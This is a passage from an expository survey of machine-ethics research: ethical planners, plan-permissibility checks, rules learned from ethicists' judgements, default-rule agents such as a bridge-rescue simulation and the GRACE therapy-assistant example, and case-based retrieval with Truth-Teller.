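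A longer list helps only if it contains different kinds of plan. Hayashi and colleagues capped the number of plans at 16 in their experiments. Suppose a hospital has 16 routes from the corridor to the ward, all taking less than 8 minutes. The planner would fill its list with plans to drive past the patient before it reached the plan to call a nurse. The robot could then truthfully claim to have chosen the most ethical of 16 plans, but the claim would be misleading because it had never evaluated calling a nurse.

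Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing alternatives by cost alone is a limitation. They suggest selecting plans from several points of view, or calling the checkers during planning. For the robot, the planner could return the cheapest plan for each combination of factors. One plan would leave NEED unanswered, another would override SECRECY and be LATE, and a third would only be LATE. These are the three options people would want to argue about, and 16 routes past the patient would count as one option. However, the number of possible combinations doubles with each new factor, so ten factors could require up to 1,024 plans.

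### Wrongs that lie in the whole plan

Testing actions one at a time is enough for a rule such as "this item may not leave the EU". Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) show in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* why it is not enough for other principles. A utilitarian who judged each action separately would reject any action that made things temporarily worse, even if it was needed for a much better result later.

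A checker can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a trolley in front of a fire exit and later leaves a laundry cage there too, and either one would block the exit. If the checker tests whether the exit would be clear without the trolley, the result is no, because the cage would still block it. Testing the cage gives the same result because of the trolley, so neither action seems to make a difference even though together they block the exit.

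Lindner and colleagues deal with this by considering what happens when the agent skips groups of actions as well as single ones. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible only if every harm in the final state would still be there whichever action or group of actions the agent skipped. Skipping both deliveries would leave the exit clear, so the plan is not permissible. The drawback is the number of possible groups, which exceeds a billion for a plan with 30 actions.

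They define six principles for whole plans and work out how hard it is to check each one:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | Skipping actions could not have avoided any harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
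| Double effect | It passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state is good overall | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan could have avoided any harm in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |

When a check is co-NP-complete, a single counterexample, such as a group of actions whose removal avoids the harm, can quickly prove that a plan fails the check. No known method can quickly rule out all such counterexamples in every case. The PSPACE-complete checks are as hard as planning itself because the checker has to consider every alternative plan. These are worst cases, and a robot with short plans might have little trouble.

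In the corridor example, the choice of principle affects which plans are permissible. The do-no-harm principle permits driving past because the patient's need existed before the robot arrived and would continue if the robot did nothing. It forbids calling a nurse if the designer counts the broken confidence as a harm. Asimov's version forbids driving past because another plan would have got the patient help. If the broken confidence and lateness both count as harms, it also forbids both calling a nurse and staying, so the robot has no permissible plan.

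These tests can produce specific reasons. In the footbridge dilemma, one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man onto the track. The double-effect test's reasons against pushing him are that the act is bad in itself and that his death is the means of saving the others.

By default, the consequence-based tests check only the final state, so they miss a harm that the plan causes and later undoes. If the robot blocks the fire exit for ten minutes and then clears it, the plan still passes. A designer can fix this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

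Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, instead write values as statements about the whole course of a plan, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous". Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay. A setting called the "degree of morality" determines where the goals rank among the values:

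| Rank of the goals | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | Ask | Ask |
| Between the two values | Sound the horn | Ask |

A hospital could use the second setting for urgent deliveries. Grandi and colleagues advise against ranking the goals above both values, because the robot would then sound its horn next to an operation.

When this method ranks one plan above another, it can identify the value or set of values that made the difference, so the robot could explain that it asked because the horn would have been dangerous. The method may be unable to order plans that satisfy different values of equal rank, unless the designer decides to count the values. It also treats each value as either satisfied or not, so it does not distinguish a short blast of the horn from a long one.

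Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two finished plans takes polynomial time, but that deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A checker that acts after the search can therefore rank a short list of plans quickly. The ranking can support a robot's claim that its plan is better than the others on the list, but usually not a claim that it is the best possible plan.

### Moral theories that steer the search

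Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use moral considerations to direct the search itself. Their planner handles actions with uncertain results, so it looks for a policy, which specifies what to do in each state at each time. A designer chooses the moral theories and ranks them, with ties allowed. Each theory has its own measure, which might be a number for someone's wellbeing or a yes-or-no answer about whether a policy breaks a rule. The planner then works in two stages:

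1. It explores possible states, guided by rough estimates of how well each measure could turn out. It drops a policy if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.
2. It compares the remaining policies by hypothetical retrospection, the 2023 procedure in which the outcomes of one choice can attack those of another. It picks the policy with the fewest attacks, weighting each by the probability of the outcome it targets.

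The moral measures therefore act during the search, while the arguments come afterwards. Unlike the data-transfer planner, this one doesn't discard an ethically better option just because of its cost, as long as that cost stays within any budget the designer sets. The budget limits the total cost the planner may incur for moral reasons before reaching its goal. Kolker and colleagues introduced it because an ethical investment program might otherwise donate to charity until the business was bankrupt. A hospital robot that stopped for every patient would have a similar problem.

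They tested the planner on the dilemma of Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. Going to Carla's house carries a 20% chance of arrest. While searching the house, Hal can leave a large payment, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small one, which has a 10% chance. Without insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step. The score below is the weighted number of attacks, so lower is better.

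| What the planner takes into account | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Both equally, and a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both equally, and a rule against stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large payment | 0.147 |

(The paper's label for the last run ranks Carla's welfare lower, but the score fits an equal ranking.)

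Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. This doesn't seem to fit their own rules, which allow an attack on Hal's behalf only if another policy gives him better prospects. Stealing already gives him the best prospects, so the objections must come from the risk to Carla.

The rule against stealing adds 0.128 to the score, which matches the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The rule is absolute, but it adds little because Hal would probably die or be arrested before taking anything. The large payment leaves the cost uncovered 30% of the time, so the addition falls to about 0.038.

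A plan to steal therefore looks more acceptable the more likely it is to fail. A smaller example in the same paper supports this. Hal takes the insulin immediately, so every outcome of stealing breaks the rule and stealing scores 1.0. The procedure favours waiting, which scores 0.84. The full study ranks the rule and people's welfare equally, as the smaller example does, but favours stealing. Someone who asked the planner to justify either choice could trace the attacks, but might still object to a score that improves as the odds of success fall.

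Steering saved little work in this study. In the runs without a budget for which the paper reports a count, the planner explored 243 of the problem's 286 combinations of state and time. Each run took around 50 milliseconds, but the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also note that some existing methods keep fewer policies for the final comparison, but could discard the one that the arguments would have favoured.

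### Arguments as steps in a plan

*Defeasible Argumentation-based Epistemic Planning with Preferences* (Teze, Godo and Simari, 2025) describes a planner that builds arguments while it searches. Like PRODIGY, it works backwards from the goal, but it can satisfy an action's precondition either with another action or with an argument for believing that the precondition holds.

In their example, a robot has to produce a home-made meal. Cooking requires ingredients, so the planner first considers searching the store cupboard. It cannot show that the ingredients are there, so it backtracks and tries ordering them from a supermarket. The robot may order only from a shop that it has reason to suggest. One argument favours the only shop because it is open, and another counts against it because its products are poor.

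The robot's two owners, Rocio and Aldo, rank these arguments differently. By rule, the planner uses Rocio's priorities at lunchtime and Aldo's at other times. Rocio gives being open a priority of 0.6 and poor products 0.4, so the robot can order the food. Aldo gives them 0.2 and 0.9, so the robot cannot order the food and has no plan. The numbers only rank the arguments.

These are preferences about shopping, but the same mechanism could handle ethical reasons. "It is acceptable to drive on" could be a condition of passing the patient. The urgent delivery would provide an argument for it, and NEED would provide one against it. If the argument against prevailed, the planner would drop that route and look for another, so the plan to call a nurse would not risk being left off a list because 16 others were more efficient.

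The planner also has to check whether each new step interferes with the rest of the plan. An action can undo a condition that another action needs or a fact that an argument relies on, and one argument can defeat another. An action can also change which priorities apply. For example, suppose the hospital ranks NEED above LATE whenever a nurse is on the ward to deal with the effects of a late delivery. If the robot calls that nurse to the corridor, it removes the condition that justified the call. The planner would have to detect this and find an alternative, perhaps calling someone else.

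Each argument in a finished plan is attached to the action it supports, so it is easy to explain why the planner considered a step acceptable. Rejected options are harder to explain, because the planner removes a failed step and its links when it backtracks. The robot would have to save those failures, as PRODIGY did, to tell the patient why it did not drive on.

The general problem is at least as hard as ordinary planning and may take exponential time in the worst case. Teze and colleagues' algorithm has no heuristics to shorten the search, and they leave tests in real settings to future work. The algorithm also looks for a plan in which each step is acceptable, but such a plan may be unacceptable as a whole. For example, it could find a good argument for leaving the trolley by the fire exit and another for leaving the laundry cage there, even if the two together would block the exit. A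 robot that used the algorithm would probably still need a check on the finished plan.

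## How can a system learn ethical rules from cases?

For most of the systems described so far, a designer had to write the ethical rules and priorities in advance. People may find it easier to say what a robot should have done in one situation than to state a rule that works in every situation, so researchers have looked for ways to learn rules from such judgements. In one approach, ethicists compare pairs of actions and a program finds a principle that fits their answers. In the other, an agent acts, and someone corrects its mistakes and explains each correction.

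### A principle from ethicists' judgements

Anderson and Anderson take the first approach in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, which deals with robots that care for older people. They start from prima facie duties, which are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them. Philosophers who defend this view say that people can see intuitively which duty should prevail in a particular case, but have not given a general principle for deciding. Anderson and Anderson use a program to infer one from cases on which ethicists agree.

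In their example, a resident refuses to take a medication, and the robot can either notify an overseer or say nothing. Each action gets a score for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it:

| Duty | Notify | Do not notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize harm | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Preventing harm matters more in this case, so notifying is the better action. The program stores the case as the two differences, (2, −2), and that verdict.

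From a set of such cases, a program named GenEth looks for conditions that cover every verdict in favour of an action and none against it. For medication reminders, which also involve a duty to benefit the patient, it learned that notifying is preferable if at least one of these is true:

- Notifying scores at least 1 point more on minimizing harm.
- It scores at least 3 points more on benefit.
- It scores no more than 1 point less on harm, 3 less on benefit and 1 less on autonomy.

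The example meets the first condition, because notifying is 2 points ahead on harm.

GenEth makes its conditions no stricter than the cases require, so that the principle can also cover cases nobody has judged. One odd result is that, under the third condition, notifying is preferable even if it is slightly worse than saying nothing on all three duties. This follows because none of the training cases ruled it out, whether or not any ethicist approved of it. It may never come up in practice, but people reading the principle could easily mistake it for a considered judgement.

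A robot can use such a principle by scoring and sorting its possible actions, taking the first, and repeating this as circumstances change. Anderson and Anderson describe an imagined robot that reminds a resident to take a medicine meant for comfort. The resident is busy talking and asks to take it later. The robot agrees, because little is at stake and it has a duty to respect the resident's autonomy. Later, after a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine, the resident ignores a second reminder and the robot tells a nurse.

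Anderson and Anderson also built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. The principle can give the robot a reason to help someone as well as a reason to hold back. But the robot uses it only to select a high-level goal, such as finding a nurse. It then pursues that goal through a series of actions that the designers consider ethically insignificant, so it would not use the principle to check whether those actions cause harm, such as by leaving a trolley in front of a fire exit.

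Anderson and Anderson check a learned principle by comparing its choices with those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. This measures agreement about what to do, so a principle could do well even if its conditions had little to do with the ethicist's reasons.

### Turning the principle into arguments

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) shows how a robot could defend its choices using a larger principle of this kind. The robot has six possible actions and seven duties. A decision tree, also learned from examples, turns the robot's observations into duty scores. The principle has ten alternative clauses, and one action is preferable to another if its scores meet all the requirements of at least one clause.

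Suppose the robot's battery is low, and a patient has refused a medication after a reminder. The robot could warn the patient or go and charge its battery. The last column gives the requirements of the clause that applies:

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Lowest difference the clause allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
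| Minimize harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimize lack of interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven differences are high enough, so warning the patient is preferable to charging.

Liao and colleagues turn this comparison into arguments. One argument supports charging on the basis of its duty scores. Another attacks the first by using the clause and the scores for warning to conclude that the scores for charging are not acceptable. No clause favours another action over warning, so nothing attacks the argument for warning, and it is accepted under Dung's rules. The robot can explain that warning does more to prevent harm, and that this matters more than a low battery and some loss of autonomy. It can leave out the duty to do good because the two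 actions score the same on it.

Liao and colleagues prove that the accepted actions are exactly those the robot could rank first when it sorts them by the principle. The arguments therefore don't change what the robot does, but they give people something specific to dispute, including the robot's view of the facts. In an earlier example from the paper, the robot plans to charge its battery because it seems low. The battery's signal then turns out to be abnormal, which supports an argument that the battery is not low. Charging now does less for the robot's readiness, so the robot looks for a task instead.

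The same example exposes a weakness in the principle, because learned clauses that each look reasonable can support opposite choices. Before the robot discovers the fault, charging is 3 points better than looking for a task on readiness and 2 points worse on doing good. One clause allows a loss of up to 2 on doing good in return for a gain of at least 3 on readiness. Another allows a loss of up to 3 on readiness in return for a gain of at least 1 on doing good. By the printed numbers, each action is preferable to the other. Liao and colleagues present charging as the only preferable action, but their definitions seem to make it a tie.

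A patient might accept the robot's facts and scores but ask why the clause is right. The ethicists' cases should provide the answer, and Anderson and Anderson say that people can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. Liao and colleagues cite duty scores and clauses in their arguments but leave the link between the principle and its cases to future work.

That missing link matters for the clause in the table, which tolerates a difference of −4 on autonomy. Scores run from −2 to 2, so −4 is the largest possible loss, and the clause sets no limit on how much autonomy the robot may sacrifice to prevent harm. Ethicists may have judged a case in which a severe loss of autonomy was worth it, or perhaps no case required the program to set a limit. If the robot could cite the cases, we could tell which explanation is correct.

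### Default rules with priorities

The ethicists' cases record which action was better and how each one scored, but not which fact should have made the difference. People usually name that fact when they correct each other, as in "You should have called a nurse, because the patient needed help." A default rule can store such a correction. John Horty, whose reason model deals with precedent, also developed a logic for reasoning with default rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, sets out the version that the agents below use.

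A default theory has three parts: a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form *X* → *Y*, and an order that gives some rules priority over others. For the hospital corridor, the facts are NEED, SECRECY, and that the robot cannot both call a nurse and tell no one. There are two rules:

- *δ*₁: NEED → call a nurse
- *δ*₂: SECRECY → tell no one

The system looks for a set of rules to act on. Relative to such a set, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

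1. The rule is triggered, meaning that its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
2. It is not conflicted, meaning that the facts and those conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
3. It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered rule with higher priority contradicts its conclusion.

A proper scenario is a set of exactly those rules that are binding relative to it. If neither rule in the corridor has priority, there are two proper scenarios, because the robot can accept *δ*₁, which puts *δ*₂ in conflict, or the reverse. If *δ*₁ has priority, it defeats *δ*₂, and the only proper scenario is the one in which the robot calls a nurse.

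These priorities hold between individual rules, so they settle some questions that the reason model leaves open. Suppose there is a third rule, LATE → go straight on, and staff have decided in separate cases that NEED outranks SECRECY and that NEED outranks LATE. For a patient with all three factors, *δ*₁ defeats each of the other rules and the robot has to call a nurse. In the reason model, it could either call a nurse or go straight on. To keep that choice open, a designer could add a rule with "SECRECY and LATE" as its premise and leave it unranked against *δ*₁.

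A system could build up such a theory one case at a time. Later researchers cite Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) as a precursor to learning reasons from feedback on cases. The idea is a natural extension of the reason model.

### An agent on a bridge

Dargasz built an agent that learns in this way and tested it in a simple simulated world. The agent has to carry a package from one shore of a river to the other across a narrow bridge. People walk about, and sometimes one falls into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push them in. The agent begins with no moral rules and repeats these steps:

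1. Note the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water.
2. Find the proper scenarios. If there are several, choose one at random.
3. If the chosen scenario requires a rescue, carry out the rescue. Otherwise continue with the delivery, but avoid any action that the rules forbid.
4. If a "moral judge" objects, it names the duty that the agent should have followed and the fact behind it. Add that rule if it is missing, and rank it above every rule in the scenario the agent acted on.

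Suppose the agent has a rule against pushing people off the bridge and a rule to rescue people from the water, but no priority between them. Someone is drowning, and the quickest way to reach them would push another person off the bridge. The agent happens to choose the rule against pushing and steps aside. The judge replies that it should have gone to the rescue, because someone was in the water. The agent then ranks the rescue rule higher whenever the two conflict.

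The rules determine what the agent should do but not how to do it, so Dargasz used rewards to train three neural networks: one to deliver the package, one to rescue people quickly, and one to predict which move would push someone off the bridge.

The judge in the experiments was a program, not a person. It had both rules built in and always put rescue first. Over 100 training runs, its corrections gave the agent the same two rules and the same priority. This shows that the method works when the judge is consistent and always names the right fact. It gives little indication of how the agent would perform with human judges, who may give vague reasons or change their minds.

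### Corrections compared with rewards

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a single combined reward for delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing anyone. An existing method calculated how much weight the moral rewards needed for the highest-scoring behaviour to be ethically best as well. Each agent then completed 1,000 test runs:

| Result | Corrected agent | Combined-reward agent |
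|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The corrected agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell in, while the other agent had learned where the accident would happen and went there to wait for it. The corrected agent saved someone in every run in which it had the chance.

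The 44 pushes are harder to excuse. The corrected agent detected a conflict between its duties in exactly 44 runs, so it seems to have pushed people only when its priorities put the rescue first. But the combined-reward agent handled the same dilemma better by waiting one step for the person on the bridge to move, and it still reached the drowning person in time.

Dargasz argues that this success comes from learning a quirk of the simulation. Neither agent could observe how long a person had before drowning, but that time was always the same, so an agent trained on rewards could learn that waiting one step was safe. A robot at a real river could not rely on a fixed time. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not show that pushing the person was right. A human rescuer might well wait a second for the bridge to clear, even without knowing exactly how long the swimmer could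 last. The corrected agent cannot consider such a delay, because its rules cover only whether someone is in the water and whether someone is on the bridge.

Dargasz then made drowning a matter of chance and started every run in the middle of the dilemma. A collision now had a 50% chance of pushing the other person into the water. Without further training, the corrected agent had these results in 1,000 runs at each level of risk:

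| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescues in time | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent kept to the same priority throughout. Dargasz sees this as an advantage when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, since so small a change should not matter morally. An agent trained on rewards might switch its behaviour at a point nobody chose. The advantage remains theoretical because Dargasz had no such agent to test, as the method for calculating the combined reward does not work when outcomes are random.

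When the rescue has only a 30% chance of success, keeping the same priority looks more like a fault, because the agent puts the person on the bridge at risk for a rescue that will probably fail. Dargasz accepts that a large change in the odds should arguably affect the priority, and that the present agent cannot take it into account. The eldercare robot's principle could in theory do better, because its duty scores come in degrees.

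Both agents also put moral duties before the delivery in every situation. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could go straight to them or take a slightly longer route that passed the delivery point. Both agents went straight to the person. Dargasz suggests the detour would probably have been permissible, and treats the strict priority of moral duties as an assumption open to debate. In a hospital, few people would want a robot to abandon an urgent delivery because a patient had asked for another blanket.

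### Knowing the rule and following it

Keeping the rules separate from the neural networks reduces the retraining needed when the surroundings change. Dargasz moved the place where people fell in from the shore to a bridge. The corrected agent kept going to the old spot and made only 99 rescues in the 396 runs, out of 1,000, where someone was in the water. The combined-reward agent made 61 rescues in 791 such runs. To repair the corrected agent, Dargasz replaced only its rescue network. (In the thesis, Dargasz reports 417 rescues after the repair but still gives 396 runs with someone in the water, so one of the figures may be wrong.) The combined-reward agent needed a new reward calculation and complete retraining. It then made a rescue in all 817 runs that called for one.

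A different change caused more trouble. Dargasz trained the corrected agent in a world where a person stood permanently on the left bridge, then moved that person to the right one. In the next 1,000 runs, the agent pushed people off the bridge 438 times and detected no conflicts. Its rule against pushing had not changed, but the network that predicts pushes had been trained without anyone on that bridge, so it failed to predict them there. Retraining this network stopped the pushing, but the agent still tried to use a route that was now closed to it and made only 586 deliveries. It made all 1,000 after Dargasz retrained the delivery network too.

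An agent in that state could explain its duties well and still fail to help the person in the water. If asked why it crossed the bridge, it could say that it was making a delivery and was obliged not to push anyone, and both statements would accurately describe its reasoning.

The judge and the agent can also have the same rule but interpret it differently. The judge expects the agent to stay off a bridge when someone is on it. The agent's network was penalized only for pushing people, so it learned to walk up close to them and stop. The judge objects, but the objection has no effect because the agent already has the right rule with the right priority. The judge's corrections change only the rules, so Dargasz would have to change the reward to alter how the agent follows them.

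Separate rules helped the method scale. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the corrected agent made all its deliveries and 568 rescues in the 577 runs with someone in the water. It pushed 40 people, again matching the number of conflicts it detected. Dargasz could not produce a combined-reward agent for comparison because calculating the weight took longer than the two-hour limit. But even this map needed only two moral rules, and a hospital would need many more.

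### GRACE and the therapy assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), among them Dargasz, extend the design to almost any kind of agent, including language models. GRACE puts moral reasoning in a separate module, which uses default rules to work out which types of action are permissible. A second module contains the original agent and chooses the action that best serves its goal. A third, the guard, checks each proposed action and blocks any that does not fit a permitted type.

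The moral module handles broad types of action, such as "protect this information" or "report the risk", and leaves details like which number to call to the second module. People usually give reasons at this broad level too. Someone has a reason to respect a patient's privacy, but rarely a reason to use an exact string of words. The moral module's rules also contain variables, so the single rule "If *X* is private data, protect *X*" covers a patient's address, diagnosis and present location.

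Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules: protect private data, and follow any wish the patient expresses. The second rule has priority. A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals where the patient will be, which is private, but it expresses no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. Because the assistant cannot get help without revealing the location, it does nothing.

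A "moral advisor", who could be a person, a committee of experts or some other authority, then says that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first checks whether the mistake came from its own rules or from another module's failure to follow them. Here it came from the rules, which permitted the assistant to do nothing. The module therefore adds the rule "If harm is foreseeable, report it" and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied.

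The patient's next message describes the same plan but adds a plea not to intervene:

| Situation | Rules that apply | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| First message, before the correction | Protect private data | Anything that keeps the location private |
| The same message, after the correction | Protect private data, report foreseeable harm | Report the risk |
| Second message | Protect private data, report foreseeable harm, follow the patient's wishes | Report the risk or follow the patient's wish |

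From one correction, the assistant has learned a general rule and a priority that people can read, and it can cite both the next time it reports a risk. If it kept a record of the incident behind them, it could cite that too. This is more useful than a changed number in a neural network because a patient or doctor could dispute the rule directly.

The example is a thought experiment. To show that the approach is feasible, Jahn and colleagues cite two software prototypes that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but they report no results from either. They are developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral reasoning slows an agent down and how reliably the agent follows its rules. They also want to find out whether the system can learn from real human overseers and whether its justifications are good.

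### When the rules do not settle the choice

The second message leaves the assistant with a conflict it cannot resolve. The rules about harm and wishes both outrank privacy, but neither outranks the other, because no correction has compared them. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the module that pursues the assistant's goal chooses between them. In the example, it chooses to report the risk because that best fits the goal of providing good therapy.

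Most people would probably approve of the result, but the assistant can justify only part of it. Its rules permitted a report, but they also permitted leaving the patient alone, so they cannot explain why it chose one over the other. The explanation lies in the second module, which may be a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read. Jahn and colleagues created a separate moral module partly to avoid this problem, but it returns in the kind of case where someone is most likely to ask for a justification.

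They suggest that the second module might estimate how likely the patient is to self-harm and whether an intervention would succeed. These are sensible considerations, but they are also moral reasons, and a therapist who had to defend breaking a patient's trust would mention them first. In GRACE they would influence the decision without appearing among the rules, so the advisor could not see or correct them.

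The outcome also depends on the goal the designers gave the assistant. If they had told it to keep patients engaged with the service, it might have respected the patient's wish, because a patient who feels betrayed may leave. The moral module would have permitted respecting the wish too.

Feedback may not fill the gap, because the advisor responds only to violations. If the assistant reports the risk and the advisor approves, the advisor gives no feedback, so the moral module learns nothing. The two rules remain unranked, and an update to the language model could reverse the choice the next time. The bridge agent is better off because it chooses at random between unranked rules. If the conflict comes up often enough, it will eventually make the choice its judge rejects and learn the priority, but choosing at random is a poor way to treat the people it meets before then.

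A designer could have the moral module report unresolved conflicts to the advisor even when the assistant chose well, so that the advisor could confirm the choice and add the missing priority. The assistant could also ask before acting if there was time, though there may not be when someone threatens self-harm. Either change would require someone to be available to answer.

Suppose the hospital robot has the rules "NEED → call a nurse" and "SECRECY → tell no one", with no priority between them. GRACE would permit both actions and leave the choice to the planner, which selects the fastest way to deliver the medicine. Driving past the patient is fastest and respects the plea for secrecy, so the robot would do that, just as it would with no ethical rules. Staff who noticed could then correct the robot so that it would call a nurse for the next patient in that position.

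## How well can a machine read a case and find the right precedent?

A correction from staff helps the next patient only if the robot recognizes that the new situation is of the same kind. More generally, a planner can't argue from a precedent it hasn't found. Suppose the case base holds one decision in favor of calling a nurse and another, from a more similar case, against it. If the search returns only the first, the robot will give a one-sided justification, and nothing in it will show that a case is missing.

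Most of the methods so far start with cases that someone has already broken into factors. A hospital's records would be written notes, so a person or a program would first have to read them and identify the factors.

### Surface likeness and moral likeness

In another invented example, a patient bumps their head on a door in the corridor, feels fine and asks the robot not to tell staff. The patient takes a blood thinner. The case base holds two notes:

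| Note | Decision |
|---|---|
| A patient bumped their head on a door in the corridor, felt fine and asked the robot not to tell staff. The patient took no medicines. | Tell no one |
| A visitor who takes a blood thinner fell off a bicycle in the car park, hit their head, felt fine and wanted to go home. | Call a nurse |

The first note matches the new situation except for one decisive fact, the blood thinner. Blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely, and a person can feel well for hours before the bleeding shows. The second note is the better precedent, even though it is about a visitor, a bicycle and a car park. A program that compared the wording would probably choose the first. The pill-sorting robot never has trouble finding a match, but only because it picks its nearest case using two features and ignores facts like the blood thinner.

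Real ethics boards have to deal with the same problem. The National Society of Professional Engineers, or NSPE, has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on whether engineers acted ethically, often citing its earlier opinions. Four of them concern safety or secrecy:

| Case | What the engineer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 82-2 | Inspected a house for a possible buyer, found it in good condition, and sent a copy of the report to the seller's estate agent | Wrong to disclose |
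| 84-5 | Carried on with a dangerous project after the client refused to pay for a full-time representative on site | Wrong to carry on |
| 89-7 | Inspected an apartment building for an owner who was selling it, learned of electrical and mechanical faults that could injure people, and told no authority | Wrong to stay silent |
| 90-5 | Inspected an apartment building for the owner's lawyer, found structural faults that threatened the tenants, and kept them secret when told to | Wrong to stay silent |

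In cases 82-2 and 90-5, an engineer inspects a home and has to decide whether to share the findings with anyone besides the client. The verdicts are opposite, and the obvious reason is that the tenants in case 90-5 were in danger while the house buyer in case 82-2 was not. NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety*, the opinion in case 90-5, gives this reason and adds that the report in case 82-2 went to the other side in a sale, whereas the lawyer and the owner in case 90-5 had no conflict of interest over the information. Someone comparing the cases still has to judge which difference matters more.

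In case 89-7, the board took its reasoning from case 84-5. In both cases, the engineer believed that people were in danger and "went along" with the client anyway. The board also discussed case 82-2, which looks most like 89-7 because both are about inspecting a home before a sale and keeping the findings private. Case 84-5 involved no inspection and no secret, so a search by topic would easily find 82-2 but could well miss the case that the board relied on.

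### Truth-Teller

Kevin Ashley, who had developed HYPO, worked with Bruce McLaren at the University of Pittsburgh on a program that compares moral dilemmas by the reasons in them. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes how the program takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short comparison.

The program receives each dilemma as a network, not as a story. The network lists who might tell the truth, who would hear it and who else it would affect. It also gives the relationships between these people, chosen from about 80 types, and the reasons for each possible action. Every reason belongs under one of four headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm. The program then takes four steps:

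1. Align the cases by matching reasons that are the same or share a heading, and mark any that appear in only one case.
2. Label each reason by how critical the consequences are, whether it is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves.
3. Decide whether the dilemmas are comparable, and select the similarities and differences worth presenting.
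4. Write the comparison in English.

One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. If two reasons are equally critical, one is stronger if it is ahead on at least one of the other labels and behind on none. The program therefore needs no weights, but it can't rank two equally critical reasons if each is ahead on a different label.

In one comparison, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit to a client that this would be Victor's first transaction of the kind the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, must decide whether to ignore the discovery that the star player is three months over the age limit. The program finds that fairness gives both a reason to tell the truth, and that this reason is stronger for Victor because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach. Terry's case for honesty is stronger in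 other ways. Terry would set an example for children and has little to gain from silence, while one of Victor's reasons for honesty is a selfish wish to win goodwill.

The program treats Victor differently when it compares his case with that of Josh, whom a murderer asks for an intended victim's address. It puts the threat to life first and reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare. It could handle the two patients with bumped heads in much the same way, as long as whoever entered the cases knew that a blood thinner made one patient's condition critical.

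McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 20 of the program's comparisons, on randomly chosen pairs of cases, as they would grade short answers from undergraduates. They mixed in two comparisons by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that some of the texts came from people, but not which ones or how many. The average scores out of 10 were:

| | Program | People |
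|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Completeness | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Sensitivity to context | 6.1 | 7.8 |

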